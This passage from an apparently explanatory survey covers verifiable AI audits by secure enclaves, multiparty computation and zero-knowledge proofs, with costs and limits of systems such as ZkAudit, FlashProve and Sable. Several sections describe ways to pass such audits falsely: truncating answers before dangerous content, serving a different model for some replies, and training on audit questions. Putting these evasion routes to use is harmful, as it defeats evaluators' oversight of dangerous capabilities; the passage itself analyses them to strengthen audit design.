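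A neutral host would remove the developer's physical access to the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves have begun checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a way to do such checks on processors from different manufacturers. The host signs a certificate for the unique number of each of its processors, and the client checks that the number in the attestation matches. This adds about five milliseconds. It works even if an attacker has stolen a key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to one chip. AMD and Intel have similar schemes for their own processors.

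The certificate shows only who manages the machine, and Sakurai assumes that this organisation keeps attackers away from it. If the developer hosts the machine, the certificate only shows that the developer has access to it. A large cloud company is not necessarily neutral either, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI models or own stakes in companies that do. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that their device could be installed by technicians, that someone could tamper with a server during delivery, and that a government could compel access. A developer might worry about compelled access if the evaluator is a government institute and the machine is in that institute's country.

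Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' enclaves, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the score more reliable but puts the weights and the questions at greater risk. If each of two enclaves has an independent 10% chance of being broken, a cheat who has to forge both attestations has a 1% chance of success, but there is a 19% chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights and the questions. The real gain in reliability is probably smaller, because attacks such as TEE.fail affect more than one manufacturer. The approach makes most sense when a false score would do more harm than a leak, for example if the weights are already public and the evaluator plans to retire the questions after the test.

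Before either side sent its secrets, the parties could also have inspectors open the server, look for unexpected parts and seal it, as nuclear inspectors seal equipment between visits. The inspectors would have a good chance of finding a DDRop board, which sits between the processor and a memory module. A memory module modified before delivery would be harder to spot. Detecting Mior would require checking the firmware, since a graphics card in an AI server would not look suspicious. The seal would also have to stay on throughout the audit, because someone can install DDRop in minutes. This seems manageable for one server and one test. If every reply to users has to come from an enclave, however, inspectors would have to watch whole data centres, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip.

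## Audits by multiparty computation and by zero-knowledge proof

Multiparty computation (MPC) removes the need for a trusted chip by spreading the audit over several computers with different owners. The tests and the weights stay secret unless too many of those owners collude.

In the small model from the homomorphic audit, the last step adds w2 = 4 to 1, the result of 2×3 − 1×5, and any result above 4 counts as dangerous help. Three servers that hold shares of both numbers can add them as before. Their new shares might be 1, 0 and 4, which add up to the correct result, 5.

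Multiplication is harder. To multiply 2 by 3, again keeping only last digits, the servers need shares of two random digits that none of them knows, say 4 and 6, and shares of the last digit of their product, 4. They subtract the random digits from the secret ones and reveal only the differences, 2 − 4 and 3 − 6, which become 8 and 7. These look random to everyone, and yet

4 + 8×6 + 7×4 + 8×7 = 136,

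which ends in 6, the right answer. Each server can compute its own share of this sum. A language model makes billions of multiplications for every token, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) names the traffic between the parties as a large part of MPC's overhead.

If the third server reports 3 instead of 4 at the end, the result drops to 4 and the test no longer counts as dangerous. Protocols for malicious parties can detect this, unlike those for honest-but-curious parties. For instance, the servers can also hold shares of every number multiplied by a key that none of them knows. To avoid detection, a server that lowers the result by 1 must also lower the second number by the key, which it can only guess. This protection takes more computation and traffic, and it covers only what happens after the parties have handed in their secrets. If a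 developer hands in a false value, such as w2 = 3, the servers will correctly compute the result for the wrong model.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) closes much of this gap with commitments. Its system, Arc, would suit a group of banks that train a credit-scoring model on their combined records without showing each other the records. After training, Arc issues a short receipt that ties the model to its data. When the model scores a customer, Arc extends the receipt to cover the customer's details and the score. A customer who doubts the decision can present the receipt and request an audit, which runs under MPC. Arc checks that every party enters the same data or model as before, and it identifies any party that breaks off the audit. The consistency check ran up to 10,000 times faster than checks built on hashes or on another type of commitment, and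 was up to a million times more compact. The MPC itself takes additional computation.

That overhead is highest for training. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica et al., 2024) estimates that training an eight-layer image network among malicious parties could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic, costing $450,000 in cloud fees. The estimate is rough and comes from researchers proposing a rival method, and an audit that only tests a finished model needs far less. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira et al., 2025) cites an MPC system, Priveri, that took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with Llama-2-7B. At that speed, 300 single-letter answers would take just under two hours, assuming longer questions did not slow it down.

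An MPC audit mainly convinces the people who took part in it, because people who read the score later have to trust that the servers' owners did not collude. By contrast, anyone can check a stored zero-knowledge proof months later.

### Proving how a model came about

ZkAudit, the system that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose instead of MPC, extends such proofs from tests to training.

1. The developer commits to every item in its training data and publishes the commitments.
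2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training uses the items, so the developer cannot pick an order that suits it.
3. The developer trains the model and proves each step. The proof covers the model's output on a few training items, the calculation of how the weights should change, and the change itself.
4. The developer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
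5. The evaluator sends an audit function F, a program that takes the data and the weights as inputs.
6. The developer runs F and publishes its output, with a proof that the run used the committed data and weights.

The proofs deal in whole numbers, and they can check only equations and entries in a table, so the developer has to express every operation in those terms. To prove that a divided by c rounds to b, for example, it supplies a remainder r such that

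2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c.

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39. If b is 3, r is 9, which is within the limit of 10. If b were 4, r would have to be −1, so the developer cannot prove the wrong answer. Earlier work always rounded down, which is simpler but lowered accuracy by around 10 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

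Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million weights. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on how precisely the system stored its numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. On pictures of skin diseases, flowers and cars, the classifiers were at most 0.7 percentage points less accurate than normally trained ones. The team ran the full training but only estimated the cost of proving all of it.

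A copyright audit, which checks that no training image resembles a rights-holder's work, cost $108 for 1,020 flower photographs. That figure apparently excludes the proof of training, since the cheapest one that kept the model within 1% of normal accuracy cost $282. A counterfactual audit of the recommender cost $8,456, because it involves training the model twice to see how a change in the inputs alters its recommendations. Checking whether the recommender was suppressing a particular film cost between $0.42 and $10.59.

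An evaluator could use the same method to check whether its test questions were in the training data. The answer would cover only the training that the developer had proved. ZkAudit allows training to start from an existing public model, whose own training data might already have included the questions.

### What the developer sees and what users get

The developer runs F, so it sees everything in F, including any test questions. The evaluator can withhold the questions until the developer has committed to its weights, so the developer can't adapt the audited model to them. But the developer can train its next model on them, so each set of secret questions can be used for only one audit.

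ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, as the OpenMined pilot did. Its proofs show that the model was trained on the committed data, but not that the data were sound. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit does not protect against someone who manipulates the training data.

A proof about the committed model also does not show that customers are using that model, a problem that Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. Proving that the replies to users come from the committed model would close this gap. Attestable Audits closes it with much less computation, but requires trust in the hardware.

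### Proofs for language models

Proofs of running a model can now cover much larger models than ZkAudit could. zkLLM, also from 2024, could handle language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM on Llama-2-7B and found that it took 388.3 seconds to prove a run and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. The paper's own method prepares its evidence in milliseconds but discloses some of the model's weights.

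The largest model with a proof so far appears to be Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. The proof uses Anthropic's FlashProve system. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that FlashProve lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it.

FlashProve keeps the weights hidden. Solberg, who developed a competing system, reports in *Sable* (2026) that FlashProve processes about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Each proof covers 1,024 tokens and, by default, checks only the model's top-ranked next token. That is enough for a multiple-choice test, and 300 questions would take about 45 minutes. TurboFHE would need nearly eight hours on the same chip, even with a far smaller model and shorter questions, but unlike FlashProve, it would hide the questions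 from the developer.

Written answers are harder to check. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. Solberg points out that the setting does not check the random choices chatbots usually make when picking words, and that it accepts truncated replies. A developer that wanted a low score on dangerous questions could therefore cut off an answer just before the dangerous part.

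Solberg's own system, Sable, does check the random choices and where the reply ends. It proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and about 19,000 of them together would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public.

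Both systems prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, so their findings may not apply to the original, as with the polynomials in Themis and the 4-bit weights in Attestable Audits. On ordinary text, the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original's in 6.8% of positions in one sample and 9.4% in another. Sable's versions of two other models scored at most 1.7 percentage points below the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A developer could remove the doubt by selling the whole-number version. Solberg built software to serve that version, and it produced text at 79% of the speed of a common 8-bit version when handling 32 requests at once.

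Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead proves the model as the company actually serves it. The system checks a random sample of the computation and allows for small rounding differences. At its default settings, a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Song accepts this because the aim is to catch companies that secretly switch to a cheaper model, which would change nearly all of the computation. This tolerance would be a serious weakness in a test of dangerous capabilities, where changing a few words can make an answer harmless. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. Song has so far produced full proofs mainly for small models, including a 450-second proof for one with 0.6 billion weights.

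Slow proving matters less in a one-off audit than in a public service. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to process the prompt, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a similar range of 70 to 95. Few companies would accept that much extra computation for every reply. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a less demanding arrangement in which the company records a fingerprint of every reply but proves only a random sample. Proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to the time spent processing prompts. A company that used the wrong model for every reply would fail the first check, but one that did so for 1% of replies would have about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks.

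Progress on training has been slower. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the fine-tuning of language models with billions of weights, using a method that trains a small number of new weights and leaves the originals unchanged. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, but it certifies properties of the finished model, not the steps that produced it. Nobody appears to have proved the full training of a large language model, so ZkAudit's account of the training data is not yet possible for the leading models.

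### When the developer knows the questions

Even a valid proof about the right model can mislead if the company saw the audit data before committing to the model. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied this case and obtained certificates of over 99% accuracy on the audit data for models that scored under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but it proved only the models' accuracy on the audit data. Standard statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data did not expose the deception.

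Most of these experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. But the weakness comes from the order of events, so it could affect an audit of any type of model. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers either did not specify when the company sees the audit data or suggested using a public dataset.

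They fix this by having the company commit to its model first. The auditor then draws fresh test data at random, and the company proves its score on them. ZkAudit can follow this order if F uses questions the developer has never seen. The fix does not work for every kind of certificate. One of the vulnerable schemes certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, and in that scheme the company, not the auditor, supplies the data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the design to future work.

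With fresh questions, the score also says something about questions that the auditor did not ask. If the auditor draws n questions at random, the chance that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than δ is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions, the chance that the score is off by more than 2 percentage points is below one in a thousand. With 300 questions, the same confidence requires a margin of about 11 points, so the true rate could in principle be 15% when the score is 4%. The formula behind these figures overstates the uncertainty, especially for rates near zero.

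Few evaluators could write thousands of expert questions about biological weapons, let alone a new set each time a developer sees the old one during an audit. Homomorphic encryption, enclaves and MPC can hide the questions from the developer, so an evaluator could reuse them.
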